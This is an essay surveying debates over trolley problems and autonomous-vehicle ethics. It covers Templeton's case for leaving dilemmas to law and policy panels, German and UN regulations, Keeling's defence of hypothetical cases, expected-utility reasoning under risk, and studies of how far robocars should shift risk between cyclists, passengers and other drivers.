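The Ford team also claims support from Thomson's 1985 paper, on the ground that rights take priority over the greater good. The paper supports the team only in part, because Thomson still thought then that a bystander may turn the trolley toward the one person. She gave up that view in a 2008 paper, as Hölzer (2025) points out in *Enter Technico*. So the Ford team's solution, which is supposed to avoid "endless philosophical debate", depends on taking one side in that debate.

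Liability law doesn't always give companies a reason to keep the car in its lane either. In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) imagines five teenagers who chase a ball into the street from behind parked cars. The car can hit them, or swerve so hard that it overturns and injures its passenger. If the company is strictly liable, it pays for every injury regardless of fault, and one payout is cheaper than five, so it saves money if the car swerves. If the teenagers' own carelessness bars them from compensation, hitting them costs the company nothing, but it would have to compensate the passenger, so it saves money if the car goes straight.

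Casey was answering scholars who want to program ethics into machines, and agrees with Templeton that the law will settle such cases. But the example shows that Templeton's argument works only where the victims' fault reduces what the company owes. The two crashes are morally identical, yet a company that minimises its costs would program opposite responses to them. Gerdes thinks the law sets out companies' duties to other people, while Casey expects companies to treat it as a list of prices. If those prices lead to bad behaviour, Casey, like Templeton, wants citizens to change the law.

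The philosopher Patrick Lin raises a broader worry in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay for *The Atlantic* about self-driving cars in general. Lin argues that law and ethics often diverge, and that sometimes no law applies. In Lin's example, a car meets a small branch poking into the road, refuses to cross the double yellow line, and stops, causing a crash behind it. The example shows the danger of following the traffic code literally, but it is a much weaker objection to following the law as a whole, given the Texas decision on fallen branches. Lin's general point still holds, because a clear legal rule can be unjust, and changing it later doesn't help the people a car hits before then.

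### A panel to take the blame

In *Let the policymakers handle the "trolley" problems* (June 2016), Templeton proposed a special panel for cases that the law leaves open. A developer facing an ethical question with no clear answer would submit it to the panel, probably with a suggested answer and an account of the technical difficulties. The panel, which would include people with technical skill, would then issue a ruling. A developer who followed the ruling would not be responsible for the result, and could appeal any ruling that impeded development.

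Rulings would have to be precise enough to turn into code, and they would have to allow for the car's uncertainty. A developer might ask what the car should do if it is 80 per cent sure that one of two motorcyclists is wearing a helmet. The panel would also have to consider how far a ruling would delay robocars or make them more expensive. Templeton told a reader that the panel's job would be to find the most "expedient" answer, not the most ethical one. It might rule, for instance, that for now cars may choose at random between hitting two pedestrians and hitting three, but that in three years they must be able to tell the difference and hit the two.

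That reader, Evan Th., doubted that any government would appoint such a panel. Its members would have to be independent of the industry, so they would lose nothing from delay, but they would get bad press if one of their rulings killed someone. They might therefore demand that cars identify every child flawlessly. Templeton answered that this would be a failure, and that the panel should be instructed to help the technology advance. Instructions wouldn't remove the incentive, because the public could name a person who died because of a ruling but not the people who died because robocars came a year late. Templeton's stronger point is that outsiders can at least make these decisions without risking ruinous lawsuits.

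He admits that neural networks turn the whole idea "upside-down". Developers train such a system on examples and can't simply write a ruling into it. They could show it drivers following the ruling, but they can hardly stage fatal crashes, so they would have to use inflatable dummies or simulations. The network might then learn quirks of the simulation instead of the rule. This is a serious problem for a car that runs on a single network from camera to steering wheel, but less so if networks only recognise objects and a separate planner chooses the path, since the planner can contain an explicit rule like Ford's.

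Himmelreich's general criticism of trolley cases offers a reason to want something like the panel. According to Keeling, Himmelreich argues that people disagree about which moral principles are true, so an answer drawn from trolley cases is unlikely to win broad acceptance. A trolley case calls for an individual's choice, but "what we in fact face is a social choice", which requires compromise.

Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. If society chose an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. Keeling adds that moral arguments can win people over, since laws against murder and theft rest partly on them and most people accept those laws. This seems right, and it applies to Templeton's panel too. The panel can settle who makes the choice and who takes the blame, but its members will still need reasons to prefer one ruling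 to another, and expedience won't always provide them.

Hölzer describes a proposal from a recent book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair to support a policy more strongly the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and to use human rights to break ties. Visitors to the Moral Machine favoured the young, but 61.1 per cent of participants in another study preferred to treat all ages equally when they had that option. Moral theories also disagree about age, so the right to equality breaks the tie against considering it. Hölzer notes that such a tie-breaker can rule out some policies without settling which of the rest is best.

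### The rules that everyone breaks

Templeton thinks the panel would be most useful for questions that cars face every day. Human drivers often bend the rules, and in some places a driver who never did so "would never get out of their driveway". His examples include stopping in front of a hydrant, rolling through stop signs, and gently bumping one in a hundred drivers who cut the car off, so that people don't learn to bully it. Google's car caused its first accident with this kind of manoeuvre, when it moved into the path of a bus that it had predicted would brake.

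The Ford principles give stricter answers to some of the same questions:

| Situation | Templeton | D'Amato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most traffic is going 10 mph over the limit | Keep up with it | Obey the limit |
| A stalled car blocks the lane beside a double yellow line | Cross the line if the other lane is clear enough | Cross if the code has an exception for obstructions and it is reasonably safe |
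| A left turn is legal only on a green arrow, but the car is almost certain it is safe | Turning makes "a lot of sense" | Wait for the arrow |
| Nobody will let the car merge | Ask the panel how hard it may push | Don't intrude on the distance owed to other drivers |

Gerdes took a looser view in an earlier chapter of the handbook *Autonomes Fahren*. He and Sarah Thornton suggested that cars follow strict rules for avoiding collisions but judge the rules of the road by their consequences, since people might not accept cars that slowed everyone down. By 2023 he was arguing that speeding with traffic has no legal basis. Strict obedience also gives legislators more control, because changing the traffic code would directly change how the cars drive. If a developer thinks a rule reduces mobility without improving safety, D'Amato and colleagues recommend taking it to regulators. Their recommendation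 is close to Templeton's idea of a panel, and the main disagreement is about what cars should do before they have permission.

Templeton's position has some tension in it, because he relies on the law to settle forced-choice crashes, yet the questions he finds most pressing are about when to break it. If a car may exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic, "the law says stay in your lane" can't be a complete answer when someone's life is at stake. He also needs Gerdes's argument that swerving into an innocent driver wrongs that driver. But Templeton is right that questions about obeying traffic law come up more often than forced-choice crashes, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests.

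### What governments decided

Three months after Templeton proposed the panel, American regulators issued a policy on automated vehicles with a 15-point safety assessment. One point was "Ethical Considerations", which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AV Policy* explained as how developers program vehicles to handle "conflict dilemmas on the road". In his *Critique of NHTSA's newly released regulations* (2016), Templeton called it "appalling" that regulations might require developers to solve these dilemmas before the cars could go on the road. He objected that the regulators wanted developers to make ethical decisions consciously, with transparent algorithms, which seemed to rule out machine learning.

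This is more consistent with the panel than it looks, because Templeton wanted regulators to answer the questions and they had asked developers to answer them. But he overstated the threat. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) describes the guidance as "not mandatory", though it says the agency might later propose to make parts of it binding and promises revisions about once a year. In Robohub's *US Department of Transportation issues guidance for automated driving*, Bryant Walker Smith still expected few developers to deviate from the guidance, and thought courts might use it to decide how a reasonable developer should act.

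Germany's ethics commission went further in 2017, concluding that nobody could program genuine decisions between one life and another in a way that was beyond ethical question. It prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features and "offsetting" victims against one another, but allowed that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It also held that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. This rule clearly protects a bystander on the sidewalk, but it is less clear whether it protects an oncoming driver, who also creates some of the risk. The commission's members couldn't agree on a consistent explanation of the rule.

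Germany's 2021 law requires an accident-avoidance system that is designed to reduce harm, puts human life first, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It doesn't settle whether a car may hit one person to save three. A 2022 decree adds that a car must not put its occupants' safety above other people's, in response to a Mercedes executive's promise to put passengers first. The rules still leave Templeton's jaywalker example open.

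A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping comes closer to settling it. It covers cars that drive themselves in limited conditions while a person stays ready to take over. According to Hölzer, such a car may swerve to avoid a crash only on three conditions:

- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
- It doesn't cause a collision with anyone else in the car's predicted path.
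- It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

This regulation would bar a car from swerving into the oncoming driver to save the jaywalkers but let it move into an empty lane. Templeton and the Ford team separately reached almost exactly the same rule. Hölzer would extend it by making braking the default in all crash scenarios until cars get much better at predicting the results of swerving.

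### How hard to brake

Braking involves choices too. A reader told Templeton in 2015 that even a car obeying the law has to make a trade-off, because hard braking might injure someone in the car or make it lose control. Templeton replied that anti-lock brakes prevent skidding and that the car should brake as hard as they allow. His reply addresses the loss of control but not the risk to the passenger or the driver behind. In Lin's example of an animal running into the road, whether to brake, and how hard, depends on how slippery the road is, how close the next car is, and whether the animal is a raccoon or a cow.

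The choice is harder when the car doesn't know whether it needs to brake. Templeton says that a robocar can't slow down for everyone on the sidewalk, because its passengers and the drivers behind it are in a hurry, but that it should slow a little for people who seem about to cross. Somebody has to decide how likely a pedestrian must be to step out before the car slows, and by how much. The model traffic code that American states base their laws on requires a speed that is "reasonable and prudent", which the programmer has to turn into a number.

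## What imagined cases can teach about sharing risk on the road

Whoever picks the probability at which a car slows for a pedestrian is deciding how much delay the pedestrian's safety is worth. Keeling, a philosopher at the University of Bristol in 2019, calls the wider question of which values a car's decision-making should reflect the "moral design problem". Designers can't avoid it, because robocars pass pedestrians every day. Philosophers disagree about whether imagined crashes can help answer it. Keeling thinks they can, even if no such crash ever happens.

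### Cases that never happen

Keeling was answering critics of trolley cases in general and doesn't mention Templeton. One argument he rejects is that trolley cases bear on dilemmas in which a car must harm someone and can choose whom, and since cars won't face such dilemmas, trolley cases are irrelevant to the moral design problem. Keeling grants for the sake of argument that cars won't face them, but replies that the conclusion still needs the further premise that a type of case matters only if cars will actually encounter it.

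Keeling thinks this premise is false and offers the ideal gas law as a counterexample. The law relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature, assuming that its particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts the behaviour of real gases well in a wide range of conditions. Keeling argues that trolley cases likewise show, under ideal conditions, how one feature of an act affects whether it is permissible.

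The comparison makes trolley cases seem a little more informative than they are. Physicists know where the gas law fails because they can measure real gases, but nobody can measure the wrongness of a real crash. Keeling claims only a "not unreasonable hope" that the lessons carry over. Imagined cases are more reliable when philosophers use them to refute a general principle, since one convincing counterexample is enough.

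In Keeling's own counterexample, a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the robocar brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, and the pedestrians will be unharmed. A car programmed only to minimise harm would have to ram him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, because requiring the car to step in and kill someone asks too much. If so, what matters is not only how much harm results but also whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

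Someone who wants cars to minimise harm could reply that people would be terrified of cars that sometimes ram motorcyclists, and that this fear is itself a harm. That reply might save the principle in practice, but it relies on effects that the example leaves out. Most people would probably object to the ramming even if nobody heard about it.

Keeling uses the example against De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who wrote that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. But a main safety goal needn't be the only thing that matters morally, so he refutes a stronger view than the one they stated. The example works better against anyone who would program a car simply to minimise deaths. It also supports Templeton's rule of braking in lane, for a reason unrelated to the manufacturer's legal bills.

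None of this shows that developers should work on trolley cases now. Templeton's modest thesis is that the work can wait, which could be true even if rare cases are instructive. Keeling's reply does count against Templeton's stronger remarks, such as "the only winning move is not to play".

### Certain deaths and small risks

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raised a different objection in 2016. In a trolley case the outcome of each choice is known, while a car on the road has to act on probabilities. Keeling quotes their view that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". They also objected that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that when a student asks whether the person who pushes the man off the footbridge would go to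 jail, philosophy teachers usually tell the student to set the question aside, which nobody can do after a real crash.

Keeling answers the point about risk with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. The car should choose the action a, from the set A of actions open to it, that gives the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be, such as one where the pedestrian steps out or one where she doesn't. The car's credence, cr(ωᵢ), is the probability it assigns to that possibility. The outcome xᵢ is what happens if the car takes action a in that world, and its utility, u(xᵢ), is how morally good or bad that outcome is. The calculation works like the severity score for the bus on the bridge, except that u can include more than harm.

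Suppose, with invented numbers, that hitting the pedestrian has a utility of −10,000, slowing down has a utility of −10 because of the delay, and slowing always prevents the collision. If the chance that she steps out is 1 per cent, keeping speed has an expected utility of −100, compared with −10 for slowing, so the car should slow. The same is true whenever the chance is above 0.1 per cent. If hitting her had a utility of only −1,000, the threshold would rise to 1 per cent.

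To maximise expected utility, a car needs both the probability of each outcome and a utility function, u. The sensors and prediction software supply the probabilities, and trolley cases add nothing to them. Keeling argues that somebody must also supply u. Trolley cases can help settle what belongs in it, for instance whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Risk complicates the calculation, but somebody still has to define u.

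This answers the claim that trolley cases are irrelevant to decisions about risk, but their role is smaller than it may seem. They don't help with the choice between −10,000 and −1,000, because classic trolley cases never weigh a life against a few seconds of delay. Risk also raises moral questions that don't arise when outcomes are certain. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) compares a one-in-two chance that one person dies with a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against about 0.67), but the second has a better chance that nobody dies, so knowing that two deaths are worse than one doesn't settle which to prefer.

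Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives another reason for caution. The US Department of Transportation then valued preventing one expected death at $9.4 million, but nobody uses that figure to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall suggests that a life should count for much more as death becomes more likely, which the standard formula doesn't allow. If that is right, a designer can't simply multiply people's judgments about certain death by a small probability. Nyholm and Smids were therefore right that risk needs its own ethics, but wrong if they meant that cases with certain outcomes contribute nothing to it.

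Some philosophers have designed "collision optimisation algorithms", which take a trolley-style crash as input and return the permissible actions. Derek Leben's, for example, calculates each person's chance of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Keeling concedes to the critics that a car is unlikely to know these chances, and that explicit rules of this kind fit badly with neural networks. He considers the objection to such algorithms "decisive". But he writes that trolley cases are "not a computer programming tool", and that complaining that they don't improve the software is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver.

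Templeton says much the same when he denies that the trolley problem has any application in designing software. He and Keeling disagree about what design includes. Keeling wants philosophers to work with engineers on what the car should aim for, which happens before anyone writes the code. One principle he thinks they should consider is Frances Kamm's, which may permit a death that is part of the event that saves a larger number of people, but not a death that is only a means to saving them.

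### Twenty centimetres to the left

Ordinary driving also affects who is likely to die. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) develop the statistical version of the trolley problem that Shariff described to Inside Science. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. Drivers who fit one haven't chosen to kill anybody, but if enough drivers fit them, more pedestrians will die. A robocar's position in its lane can have the same kind of effect.

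Suppose that a fleet of robocars drives 10 billion miles a year and passes cyclists a billion times. Its developers can keep the cars in the centre of the lane or have them pass further to the left, which is safer for the cyclists but brings the cars closer to oncoming traffic. The figures here are invented:

| Position when passing | Cyclists killed per year | Passengers killed per year | Total |
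|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 cm to the left | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 40 cm to the left | 20 | 42 | 62 |

Moving 20 centimetres lowers a cyclist's risk by only 15 in a billion per pass, or 0.015 micromorts. Over a year, though, the move saves 15 cyclists and kills 10 more passengers. A company that thought only of its customers would stay in the centre, and one that wanted the fewest deaths would move 20 centimetres. A company that thought cyclists deserved special protection because they endanger others less might move 40.

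The objection that such cases are rare does not apply to this version. At Templeton's guess of one forced choice per 100 billion miles, the fleet would face one every ten years. Even if the fleet's lane position affected only one death a year, that would be ten times as frequent as forced choices. But the example also supports Templeton's ranking, since it suggests that developers should work on lane position before brake failure.

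Goodall describes a 2014 Google patent in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, who never agreed to this arrangement. The patent shows that Google had the idea, but not that its cars drive this way.

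In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl put a similar choice to 1,807 members of the public in Germany. They showed each participant a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 steps to where they thought it should drive. The chance of a collision was always very small, but it was lowest in the middle and rose faster and faster as the car neared either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each participant saw one of 29 situations, which varied in how many people were in the other cars, whether a cyclist was on the right, and whether the participant was riding in the self-driving car.

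On average, participants left modestly more room for the car with more people in it, although this raised the overall chance of a crash. They moved the self-driving car about two steps away from the fuller car for each extra person in it, or about nine steps when the numbers changed from one against one to five against one. Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could have been due to chance.

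People who imagined themselves in the self-driving car positioned it in about the same place as people who imagined it empty. They seem to have understood the risk to themselves, because 92 per cent of the 108 people in a follow-up study knew that the middle was safest. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about small risks than about certain death, and that the conflict Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 may be milder on real roads.

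This goes further than the evidence. The 2016 participants became selfish when choosing a car for themselves. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy, so they may have measured only what people approve of. They propose a better test, in which participants lose money whenever "their" car crashes. The sample is also less representative than it sounds. Their preprint, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), reports that only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered both control questions correctly, so the study excluded more than half of them.

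Still, the study is better evidence about lane position than the Moral Machine. Visitors to that site also preferred to save more lives, so at least one judgment about deaths that are certain seems to carry over to small risks. The study also shows the limits of an answer that Templeton would like. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always the least risky response to a trolley-style emergency, given how tyres grip and how little information the car can have. Even if that is true in every emergency, it doesn't determine how much room a car should leave a cyclist in normal driving.

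### Other reasons for impatience

Goodall shares Templeton's irritation with the press, but he worries that critics can dismiss the whole ethics of automated cars by attacking trolley cases, which are easy targets. He would keep the cases as a stress test for the rules a car follows. For instance, a car that always maximised overall safety would choose to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and this unfair result suggests that the car should ignore helmets. For most decisions, Goodall recommends risk management, which extends the severity calculation from the bus example to ordinary driving.

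Another Google patent shows how this might work. A car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it can move into the left lane for a better view. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, for a penalty of 1. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a severity of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, for a penalty of 2. The penalties for all four kinds of crash add up to 6.5. If the car is planning to turn right at the light, the inconvenience of interfering with the turn adds another 50, which is more than all the crash penalties combined.

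Goodall stresses that these numbers are only examples, but they let anyone see, and dispute, that hitting a pedestrian counts as 2,000 times as bad as spoiling a turn. The method also always recommends an action. By contrast, a car that must avoid other vehicles above all else might speed up for a 1 per cent chance of missing one, even when braking would lead to a much milder crash.

But adding up risks can hide who bears them. If cars kept a longer distance behind heavy vehicles because those do more damage, they might hit small, cheap cars more often, and the owners of those cars might mostly be poor. Goodall therefore borrows a list of questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether the person deciding benefits from other people's exposure. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety,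 raises a similar concern about deployment, and thinks that who decides when a car is ready matters more than trolley cases. This complicates Templeton's calculation of the lives lost to delay, because even if deploying now would save thousands of lives, it doesn't follow that the company selling the cars should decide whether they are ready.

De Freitas and colleagues want to test whether cars have the common sense that ordinary driving requires. This closely fits Templeton's priorities, and the robotaxi failures so far, which involved school buses and a dragged pedestrian, suggest that common sense is worth testing. But somebody still has to set the pass mark, such as how much room a car must leave when it passes a bicycle. Common sense may not settle that when more room for the cyclist means more danger for the passenger.

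In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers who use trolley cases and other dilemmas to validate a machine's ethical decisions misunderstand what the dilemmas are for. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against, and philosophers still disagree about the right verdicts in many of these cases.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) still treats the trolley problem as an engineering specification, though it concedes that the problem "was never intended to be" one. It proposes a component that learns a car's ethical choices from human feedback, meaning that people's preferences steer the training. The component has two versions, one that aims to minimise casualties and one that rules out using people merely as means. Somebody must choose between them, and human feedback can show which one people prefer but not which one is right.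 Keeling and LaCroix would both object to the project, and here Templeton would agree with them.

Other recent work has moved towards everyday risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents a planner that can minimise risk as any road user would see it, not just as the car does. For example, when a car cuts in front of a slower vehicle, the manoeuvre may be objectively safe but still frighten the people behind. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, repeats the objections of Nyholm and Smids and endorses Patrick Lin's view that routine design choices matter more than occasional dilemmas. Yet Hölzer observes that the literature still concentrates on crashes in which a car must distribute unavoidable harm, so Templeton's complaint about the attention given to such cases still applies.

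### What Templeton grants the original puzzle

In *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, Templeton says that the original trolley problem "has a real function which is quite useful here", because it helps people understand their own moral thinking. He had asked a friend whether it would be acceptable for 100 people to die in testing if robocars then saved a million, and the friend was sure that it would not. Templeton explains this reaction with a case in which derailing the trolley would save several people but kill a man asleep in his house. He suggests that people are reluctant to derail it because the sleeping man isn't involved. He wants people to think about road testing as they already think about the small risks of driving.

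Templeton does here what Keeling recommends. He uses an imagined case to identify something that seems to matter, whether the victim was involved, and then asks how it applies to cars. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White also find the distinction between involved and uninvolved people in the early trolley papers, and think it should guide how cars crash. Templeton uses the distinction only to explain how people feel about testing, but it could also help a designer decide how much risk to move from passengers to cyclists.

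He also writes that the real moral issue in driving is deliberately exposing other people to risk, especially to unacceptably high risk. Goodall could agree with all of this. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that road users accept some risk, but a company shouldn't increase it significantly without their permission. Templeton answered that tests with safety drivers were no more dangerous than ordinary driving. That is a good answer if the total risk stays the same or falls, but it doesn't cover a fleet that makes the roads safer overall but more dangerous for cyclists.

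Nyholm has moved closer to Keeling as well. In 2023 he still thought the differences between trolley cases and real crashes mattered, but he recommended using the comparison alongside other methods, partly because working out where it fails shows what is important on the road. He and Keeling now disagree mainly about how much the cases can teach, and neither expects them to be enough. They disagree with Templeton about whether the people who choose a car's values should consult such cases or leave them to the classroom. Nobody in this debate has yet produced an agreed rule for how much danger a car may move from one person to another.
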